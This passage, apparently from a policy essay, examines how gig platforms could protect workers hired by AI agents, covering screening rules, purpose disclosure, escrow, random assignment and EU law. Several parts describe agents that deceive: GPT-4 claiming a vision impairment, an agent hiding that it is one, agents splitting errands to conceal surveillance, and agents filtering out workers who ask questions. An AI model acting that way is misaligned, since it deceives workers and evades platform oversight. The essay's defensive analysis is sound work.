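Upwork has the strictest known rules. Since 30 June 2026, a limited trial has let users connect outside agents to their accounts. *Change record* (2026), by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, describes three levels of permission. An agent can search and read profiles freely. It can draft messages and job posts, but its user must confirm them. The user must log in to Upwork to approve anything that involves a contract or money. Anything the agent writes to other users must carry a label saying an AI wrote it.

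Under these rules, a person makes the final decision, but the agent can still decide which profiles that person sees. Upwork is also testing its own AI for finding workers. According to a second ConductAtlas *Change record* (2026), the trial sends freelancers automatic invitations, which they can ignore. A preference for compliant workers could therefore arise in the platform's software as well as in the client's.

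Fiverr's position on agents that buy services is unclear. Krook describes agents working there through a user's own login, so the worker sees no sign that an agent is involved. Taskrabbit's *Global Terms of Service* make the client responsible for choosing or approving the worker, even when the client uses one of the site's features to choose faster. It is less clear how that clause applies when an outside agent chooses the worker.

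Mechanical Turk has long let software post tasks, and its *Participation Agreement* treats access "by automated means" as acceptance of the terms. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* forbids workers from using bots to complete tasks but has no similar ban for requesters. The policy does ban posting on behalf of third parties without Amazon's written consent. That might cover a service that posts for many people's agents, but probably not an agent that uses its owner's account. Amazon closed the site to new customers on 30 July 2026.

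Prolific advertises directly to agents and promises that they can recruit a group of people with "no manual study setup". According to its *Product Updates*, Prolific runs more than 50 checks on participants, including checks of identity documents, and offers clients double their money back if a participant in a qualifying study turns out to be an AI agent. It could offer participants a similar guarantee about their clients, which they might welcome.

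| Platform | Can an agent hire? | Must a person approve the hire? | Does the worker learn that an agent is hiring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RentAHuman | Yes | No | Only if the poster declares it |
| Upwork | Yes, in a limited trial | Yes | Yes, from a label on messages and job posts |
| Fiverr | In practice, through a user's login | Unclear | Unclear |
| TaskRabbit | In practice, through a user's login | The client must choose or approve the worker | Unclear |
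| Mechanical Turk | Yes, for existing customers | No | Unclear |
| Prolific | Yes | No | Unclear |

### Who is hiring, and why

A platform could require every agent to have a verified principal, meaning a named person or company that answers for what the agent does. This would help workers see whom they are dealing with and give the police someone to question. Honest clients would have to spend a little time on verification and give up some privacy. The platform could limit that loss by keeping the client's name on file and showing workers only that it has verified the client.

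Identity checks often fail because people sell their identities. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI-training work, partly controlled by criminal networks. An agent could even hire someone to pass the check for it. At least one RentAHuman listing has already offered to pay for verified accounts. HCAMag's *AI’s latest side hustle* warns that someone who gets hold of an agent's credentials could misuse them. The client who passed the identity check would then be another victim.

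A verification badge can also make a bad job look safe, since checking a client's passport shows who the client is but reveals nothing about the job. Mehta and Deshkumar found RentAHuman's "certified" badge on several of the listings they considered a problem.

Platforms could also give requesters a public record. Human Pages, the small rival to RentAHuman, shows each agent's total and completed jobs on its profile, according to PolicyLayer's *HUMANPAGES TOOLS*. Workers could then avoid agents that often abandon jobs. But a bad agent could start again under a new name unless the platform ties its record to the verified person or organisation it works for.

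RentAHuman could easily label agents, because its servers already record whether each listing came from the web page, the API or MCP. Mehta and Deshkumar propose showing workers which of these a listing came through. The label would miss agents that use a browser and would sometimes mark a person with a script as an agent, but it would be much better than describing nearly everyone as human. Honest agents might lose some applicants, which Luna tried to avoid by not saying in its job advertisement that it was an agent.

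A label would probably make little difference to ordinary errands. It would help most when a request is openly wrong, because that is when people seem to resist an AI's instructions.

For tasks that look innocent, it would help more to add a required field to each listing where the requester states the task's purpose, for example that the photos are for a fire inspection. Applicants would then not have to slow down a job by asking, so those who care about the purpose would be at less of a disadvantage. None of the six platforms is known to require this for every task, though Amazon Mechanical Turk requires clients to tell workers what data they collect from workers and how they will use it.

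Platforms could require every listing to state the job's purpose. At present, an agent that won't lie can hire people for a harmful plan by leaving the purpose out. A required field would force it to reveal the plan or give up the listing. A dishonest client could invent a purpose, but the false answer would be useful evidence later. The field would help less when a plan is split into separate jobs, because an answer like "we need a van on Friday" may be true and still not reveal the plan.

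Some honest clients need secrecy too. A restaurant chain that pays people to pose as customers can't announce this to its staff, and someone planning a surprise party has a similar problem. These clients could tell only the platform what the job is for, provided that a platform employee reads the explanation.

### Screening the listings

Screening can remove a harmful task before anyone has to refuse it, which matters most when a plan needs only one helper. Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple rules on their 303 listings from RentAHuman:

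| What the rule looks for | Listings flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to create accounts | 8 | 0 |
| Shared login details | 4 | 0 |
| Payment or contact outside the platform | 18 | 0 |
| Help with passcodes | 1 | 0 |
| Secrecy or impersonation | 2 | 0 |
| Many places at low pay | 35 | 1 |
| Paid follows on social media | 5 | 0 |
| Any of the seven | 52 | 1 |

The rules caught all 51 listings that the researchers counted as abusive, with one false alarm. That is a good result for such crude rules, and it shows that RentAHuman could have blocked some obvious abuse with little effort. One listing that asked for 100 accounts with shared passwords had stayed up for its full run.

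But the test makes the rules look better than they are. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after labelling the same listings, so they could fit them to abuse they had already seen. They argue that this order prevents circularity, but it only keeps the rules from influencing the original labels.

The labels also depended partly on the rules. One researcher had considered two listings borderline, and after the rules flagged them, both researchers agreed to count them as abusive. If they had decided otherwise, there would have been three false alarms. The researchers also did not count obvious spam and test posts as false alarms. If only the 33 listings in their six kinds of abuse were abusive, at least 19 of the 52 flags were wrong.

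A fairer test would apply the rules unchanged to listings the researchers had never seen, such as YeckehZaare's 779 task listings from May. Even that would show only how the rules perform against people who don't know about them.

Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge that a careful poster could reword a request, keep messages on the platform or break a large listing into smaller ones. Breaking up listings would evade the rule about many places at low pay. The other six rules produced 38 flags between them, so at least 14 of the 52 flagged listings were caught only by that rule.

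False alarms would also matter more on a larger site with a smaller share of harmful listings. The rules wrongly flagged one of the 252 listings that the researchers considered harmless, a rate of about 0.4%. On a site with 10,000 listings, ten of them harmful, the same rules would flag about 40 harmless listings along with the ten. Staff could easily check 50 listings, but automatic removal would mostly take down listings from honest clients.

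A small platform could have someone read every listing. After its first week, RentAHuman received about 10 to 15 public listings a day, so one employee spending five minutes on each could have read each day's listings in little more than an hour. Agentalent, a site where companies hire AI agents, says on its *Trust & Safety* page that its staff review every job before publication.

A human reviewer can judge context better than a list of keywords can, but may still approve a well-disguised errand. JURIST gives the example of an agent trying to learn somebody's daily routine. The agent pays one worker to note when a person leaves a building in the morning, another to photograph a second address in the afternoon and a third to record which car is parked at a third address at night. Each listing might pass review on its own.

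The platform can catch this kind of task splitting only by linking related listings. It could group jobs by account, payment card, place and time, then show the whole group to a reviewer. Ordinary businesses would set off this check constantly; for example, a chain of shops might also want photos of several addresses. The check would work best if the platform also verified the person or company behind each agent, since otherwise an agent could post each errand from a different account. Limits on how fast an account can post, which Mehta and Deshkumar also recommend, would give reviewers time to notice the pattern.

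### Protecting people who ask questions

Workers need to be able to raise doubts without losing the job or future jobs. A platform could remove remarks about a worker's questions from public reviews and leave justified refusals out of the worker's completion rate. This would stop other requesters from using those records to avoid people who object. Requesters would also lose some information, including which workers ask endless questions to avoid starting.

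However, the requester who received the question already knows who asked it. An agent that keeps its own notes could avoid that worker next time, and could give three stars without saying why. Platforms could address this by separating the question from the person who asked it. Public bodies often do this when they buy something. A bidder submits a question, and every bidder sees the answer without learning who asked. A gig platform could add a similar page to each listing.

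If the platform also delivered applications in batches, say once an hour, workers would not fall behind by waiting for an answer to a question. Together, these two rules would address both reasons for an agent to prefer quiet applicants, because it could not tell who had asked questions and would save no time by avoiding them. An hour's wait would be inconvenient for someone who needs a parcel moved immediately, so the platform might exempt urgent jobs. It would need to give those jobs an extra review, or a harmful requester could call every job urgent.

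Workers who ask questions halfway through a job are harder to protect, because the agent knows whom it hired. The platform could let them go to its staff, who would put the questions to the agent as routine checks. On a job with only one worker, the agent might still guess who asked.

Refusing partway through also costs the worker money. Someone who crosses town for a $25 job and then finds that the client wants a neighbour's alarm code has already spent time and bus fare. If one job in a hundred ended in a justified refusal and the platform paid the worker half the fee each time, it would spend an average of 12.5 cents per job, or 0.5% of the price. If one job in twenty ended that way, it would spend 2.5%.

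A few workers would invent concerns to get half the money without doing the work. The platform could have staff decide which claims to pay and watch for people who claim often. It should still let them refuse as often as they like, since the payment is meant to help workers afford to refuse. None of the six platforms is known to pay for a justified refusal.

Escrow should support this protection, but on RentAHuman it comes too late for anyone who does the work while applying. Mehta and Deshkumar propose locking the escrow so that once people have applied, a requester must pay or formally reject them before closing the task. Workers whose pay is secure also have less reason to keep a client happy.

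A requester can still reject good work, so the platform needs someone to settle disputes. KlawWorker, a small marketplace for agents, requires them to review work "in good faith", but that rule only helps if it is enforced. Secure escrow also guarantees payment for harmful jobs. Upwork can hold or redirect money in escrow at its own discretion, according to ConductAtlas' *Upwork Terms of Service*. That power could stop a criminal's payment, but it could also leave an honest worker unpaid. When a platform freezes a suspicious job, it should use its own funds to pay the worker who reported it. Otherwise, few workers will report anything until they have been paid.

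### A report that somebody reads

Of the six platforms, Amazon Mechanical Turk has the clearest published way to report a task. It asks workers to use the "Report this HIT" link on each task (a HIT is a small job), and it reserves the right to block transactions, withhold funds and suspend accounts. Its policy also bans several kinds of work that people offered on RentAHuman, including tasks that require registering on another site and tasks that contain personal information about third parties. A Mechanical Turk worker who saw a request to find a named person could cite this policy.

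A reporting link helps only if reports reach someone who can stop the task in time. A plan that needs one helper for one afternoon could be over before a weekly review. The platform could pause a task automatically when a worker reports it, then have a person decide within a few hours whether to restart it. People could file false reports to block a competitor's jobs, so staff would need to deal with those too.

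Responding to workers' alarms faster and more carefully could protect people as much as having more alert workers would. In the earlier example with fifty helpers, acting on four in five alarms instead of one in five would raise the chance of stopping the plan from about 40% to 87%, even if the workers were no more alert. With a single helper, it would raise the chance only from 1% to 4%.

A platform could also pay attention to refusals, which may contain useful information even if nobody files a report. Suppose half of the people who receive a harmful task refuse it and give a reason, while only one in twenty refuses a harmless but odd task. The platform offers the task to one person at a time and sends it for review after a fixed number of refusals. The chance of a review before the task is full would be:

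| Review after | Harmful, one helper | Odd but harmless, one helper | Harmful, ten helpers | Odd but harmless, ten helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One refusal | 50% | 5% | 99.9% | 40% |
| Three refusals | 12.5% | 0.01% | 98% | 2% |

A limit of three refusals would therefore work well for large jobs, but a job for one person would need review after the first refusal. These figures depend on people giving honest reasons for refusing. Reece Rogers, who stopped answering the agent, would not have counted as a refusal. The figures also depend on each person seeing the harm, so they don't apply to jobs split up well enough to hide it.

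### Choosing workers at random

A more radical rule would take the choice of worker away from the agent. The requester would set the necessary qualifications, such as a driving licence or good Spanish, and the platform would pick at random from the people who met them. Ratings and rehiring would then be far less useful for finding compliant people. In the earlier example, where the agent avoided people who might speak up, the chance that at least one of fifty helpers would raise an alarm fell to 24%. Random choice would bring it back up to 92%.

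Under random assignment, honest clients could not rehire a photographer whose work they liked, and good workers could not build up regular customers. A platform might therefore use it only for higher-risk jobs, such as entering someone's home or photographing a building's security.

Agents could also get round the rule by asking for oddly specific qualifications that only a favourite worker has, or by cancelling and reposting until they get someone they like. The platform would have to review unusual requirements and limit cancellations. It would also have to draw from everyone qualified, not only those who answered the listing, because suspicious wording could already have put off workers with doubts.

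Prolific comes closest to this arrangement, since an agent there recruits a group instead of comparing individual profiles, though participants decide which studies to join. Gigclaw, another small marketplace, hides workers' names from agents unless the workers agree to share them. It still gives agents anonymised performance figures, which could favour compliant people if refusals lower those figures.

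### Test tasks

A platform can test whether its workers object to suspicious tasks by posting some of its own. It might offer a job photographing the staff entrance of a building it has rented for the test, and record who asks why, refuses or reports the job. Nobody would be in danger, and the platform would pay everyone who took part.

The most useful test would compare workers whom agents hire often with workers drawn at random. If half of the random group refused but only 40% of the agents' regulars did, something would be filtering out people who object. As in the experiment on choosing applicants, detecting that gap would take about 390 people in each group. Measuring a 5% reporting rate to within about two percentage points would take about 450 people, and paying them RentAHuman's median price of $25 would cost roughly $11,000. Workers complete so few jobs through the site that it would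 have to spread the tests over many months to keep them from noticing.

Platforms would need to keep each worker's test result secret, because a harmful requester would want a list of workers who did a doubtful job without asking anything. Tests could also make workers suspicious of every unusual errand, or lead them to treat a real crime as another test. The platform could reduce the second risk by telling workers that tests exist and that reporting a suspected test is always the right response.

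### Why a bank's questions work

Some businesses already question their customers routinely. Banks must check who a customer is, who ultimately owns a company that opens an account, and what the account is for. They also watch for payments that don't fit the answers. In the United Kingdom, a bank that suspects a payment involves criminal money can report it to the National Crime Agency. It must then hold the payment until the agency consents or seven working days pass without a refusal. A bank employee who warns the customer about the report may be committing a crime.

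Whether these questions work depends little on the character of the employee who asks them. Every bank has to ask, so a customer can't avoid the questions by going to another bank. The bank can compare the answers with company registers and past payments. Asking does the employee no harm, and a bank that doesn't ask can lose a lot of money. In October 2024, TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion after it failed to prevent money laundering through its US branches.

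Companies that synthesize DNA to order show what happens when these conditions are weaker. Many of them compare orders with databases of dangerous sequences and check that the customer belongs to a real laboratory, but most countries have no law requiring this. Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested the system by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, splitting the sequence among several orders. Results released in 2024 showed that 36 of the suppliers sent the fragments. An agent could split an errand in a similar way.

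Gig platforms should ask the awkward questions before a worker sees the job. A courier can't search a company register from a doorstep, and an agent can replace a courier more easily than it can replace a platform. Eurofound's *Upwork rolls out AI agent and updates its global ToS* reports that Upwork forbids users to exchange contact details or talk outside the platform before a contract starts, even if the client asks. This keeps conversations where Upwork can see them, but it also makes it harder for a worker to phone the client's office and check a story, which is another reason for the platform to check first.

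Banks' methods have drawbacks too. An attorney tried to register on RentAHuman from Iran and learned that paid tasks were not available there. The attorney's JURIST commentary argues that automated compliance often blocks far more people than the law requires. A platform that checked clients this way could shut out honest people from whole countries and still miss criminals with passports from other countries.

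### Who the client is in law

A worker who refuses a job or isn't paid may need to make a claim against somebody, but an AI agent can't be sued. Who counts as the client is unsettled, though the larger platforms try to answer this in their terms. ConductAtlas reports that Upwork makes users responsible for everything their agents do, including actions the users never approved.

Software can already legally make a contract for somebody. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows a person to form a contract with another party's "electronic agent", even if nobody on the other side reviewed the deal. In a simple case, that makes the account owner the client. It is less certain who the client is when a company runs an agent for its customers, when one agent instructs another, or when an agent agrees to something that its owner could not have foreseen.

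The employment status of hired people is also unsettled, and it affects how safely they can refuse, as the case of the Stockholm baristas suggests. JURIST argues that a worker has a stronger claim to be an employee when software specifies every detail of a task and leaves no room for judgement. Courts disagree even about Uber drivers, whom the UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 were workers entitled to the minimum wage. An appeal court in Amsterdam reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026.

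A half-hour errand will rarely count as employment, even if the instructions are exact. Platforms also write their terms to avoid the question of employment. Taskrabbit states that it is not an employer of any user, and Upwork leaves it to the client to decide whether a worker is an employee. If the client is an agent, that duty presumably falls to its owner, who may not know that it has hired anybody.

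### What EU law adds

The EU's Platform Work Directive gave member states until 2 December 2026 to pass national laws implementing it. It says the law should presume an employment relationship when a platform directs and controls somebody's work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Its rules on automated management also cover self-employed people. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The worker can get written reasons and ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply.

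These rights would help someone whose account was closed for refusing a job. The directive also requires platforms to give workers a private way to contact one another. This could be one of the better defences against task splitting, because people who photographed the same warehouse on different evenings might tell each other what they were hired to do.

But the directive regulates the platform, not its customers. The rules can apply when Upwork's own AI chooses whom to invite, but mostly don't when a client's agent chooses from a list of applicants. The directive also covers only platforms that organise people's work and use automated systems to monitor or make decisions about them. RentAHuman could argue that it just introduces the two sides, although its control of payment would count against that argument. And in a country that has missed the deadline, workers generally can't enforce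 the directive directly against a private company.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The rule doesn't apply if this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

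Article 50 appears to cover an agent that messages a worker in the EU. GPT-4's story about a vision impairment is the kind of concealment the rule should prevent. Most listings on RentAHuman come from people, so a developer would have a weak argument that the site's advertising makes it obvious when a worker is dealing with an AI. It is less certain whether a listing counts as direct interaction before any messages are sent. The duty falls on the system's provider, so a user who tells an ordinary assistant to pose as a person may not be breaking Article 50. The rule also doesn't require anyone to tell the worker who the principal is or what the job is for.

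Another part of the AI Act classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk, which brings duties such as human oversight. Those duties were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, possibly until December 2027. It is unclear whether a general-purpose assistant counts as a recruitment system when it picks someone for an errand.

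### Losing customers to laxer sites

The main objection to all these rules is that agents can move to laxer sites, where workers who followed the agents would have less protection than before. At least one company, rentme, already hopes to compete by being laxer. Its *The last-mile layer for AI agents* advertises a South African marketplace, not yet open, with "No CAPTCHAs. No rate limits." Mehta and Deshkumar's recommendations include the limits that rentme promises to leave out.

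The objection is stronger for some rules than others. Honest clients would hardly notice a reporting line, a label or a lock on escrow, so a platform could introduce these by itself. Random assignment and hourly batches of applications would inconvenience every client. A platform that adopted them alone could lose a lot of business, so those rules probably need to apply to competitors too.

Payment companies could get marketplaces to verify principals faster than anyone else could. RentAHuman uses ordinary cards and bank transfers, according to JURIST, so it depends on firms that can refuse to serve it. In December 2020, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on Pornhub after reports of illegal videos, and within days the site removed everything that unverified users had uploaded. Card companies could similarly demand verified principals from every marketplace that takes cards.

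Pressure from payment companies would not reach marketplaces that use cryptocurrency. Only 13 of the 303 listings that Mehta and Deshkumar collected were priced in cryptocurrency, but that share could grow if cards became harder to use. Payment companies also act mainly on their own legal and commercial risks. They might drop a whole marketplace over bad publicity, whether or not its workers could refuse a job.

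Model developers could train or configure agents to use only marketplaces that meet a basic standard. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that the software connecting agents to a marketplace should require a person's approval for high-risk categories. Developers can also act against users. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes how the company shut down networks behind "task scams" and shared what it learned with other companies and the authorities. OpenAI adds that it can't verify what happens outside its own tools, which is where a hired person would be. Developers also can't control someone who runs an open model privately.

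Law is slower, but it can require the same checks of every platform that serves a country's workers, wherever the platform is based. A lax site abroad could ignore the law for a while, but to hire someone in Budapest it still needs a worker there to sign up and a way to pay them. Regulators can act against both the payment company and the site's local advertising.
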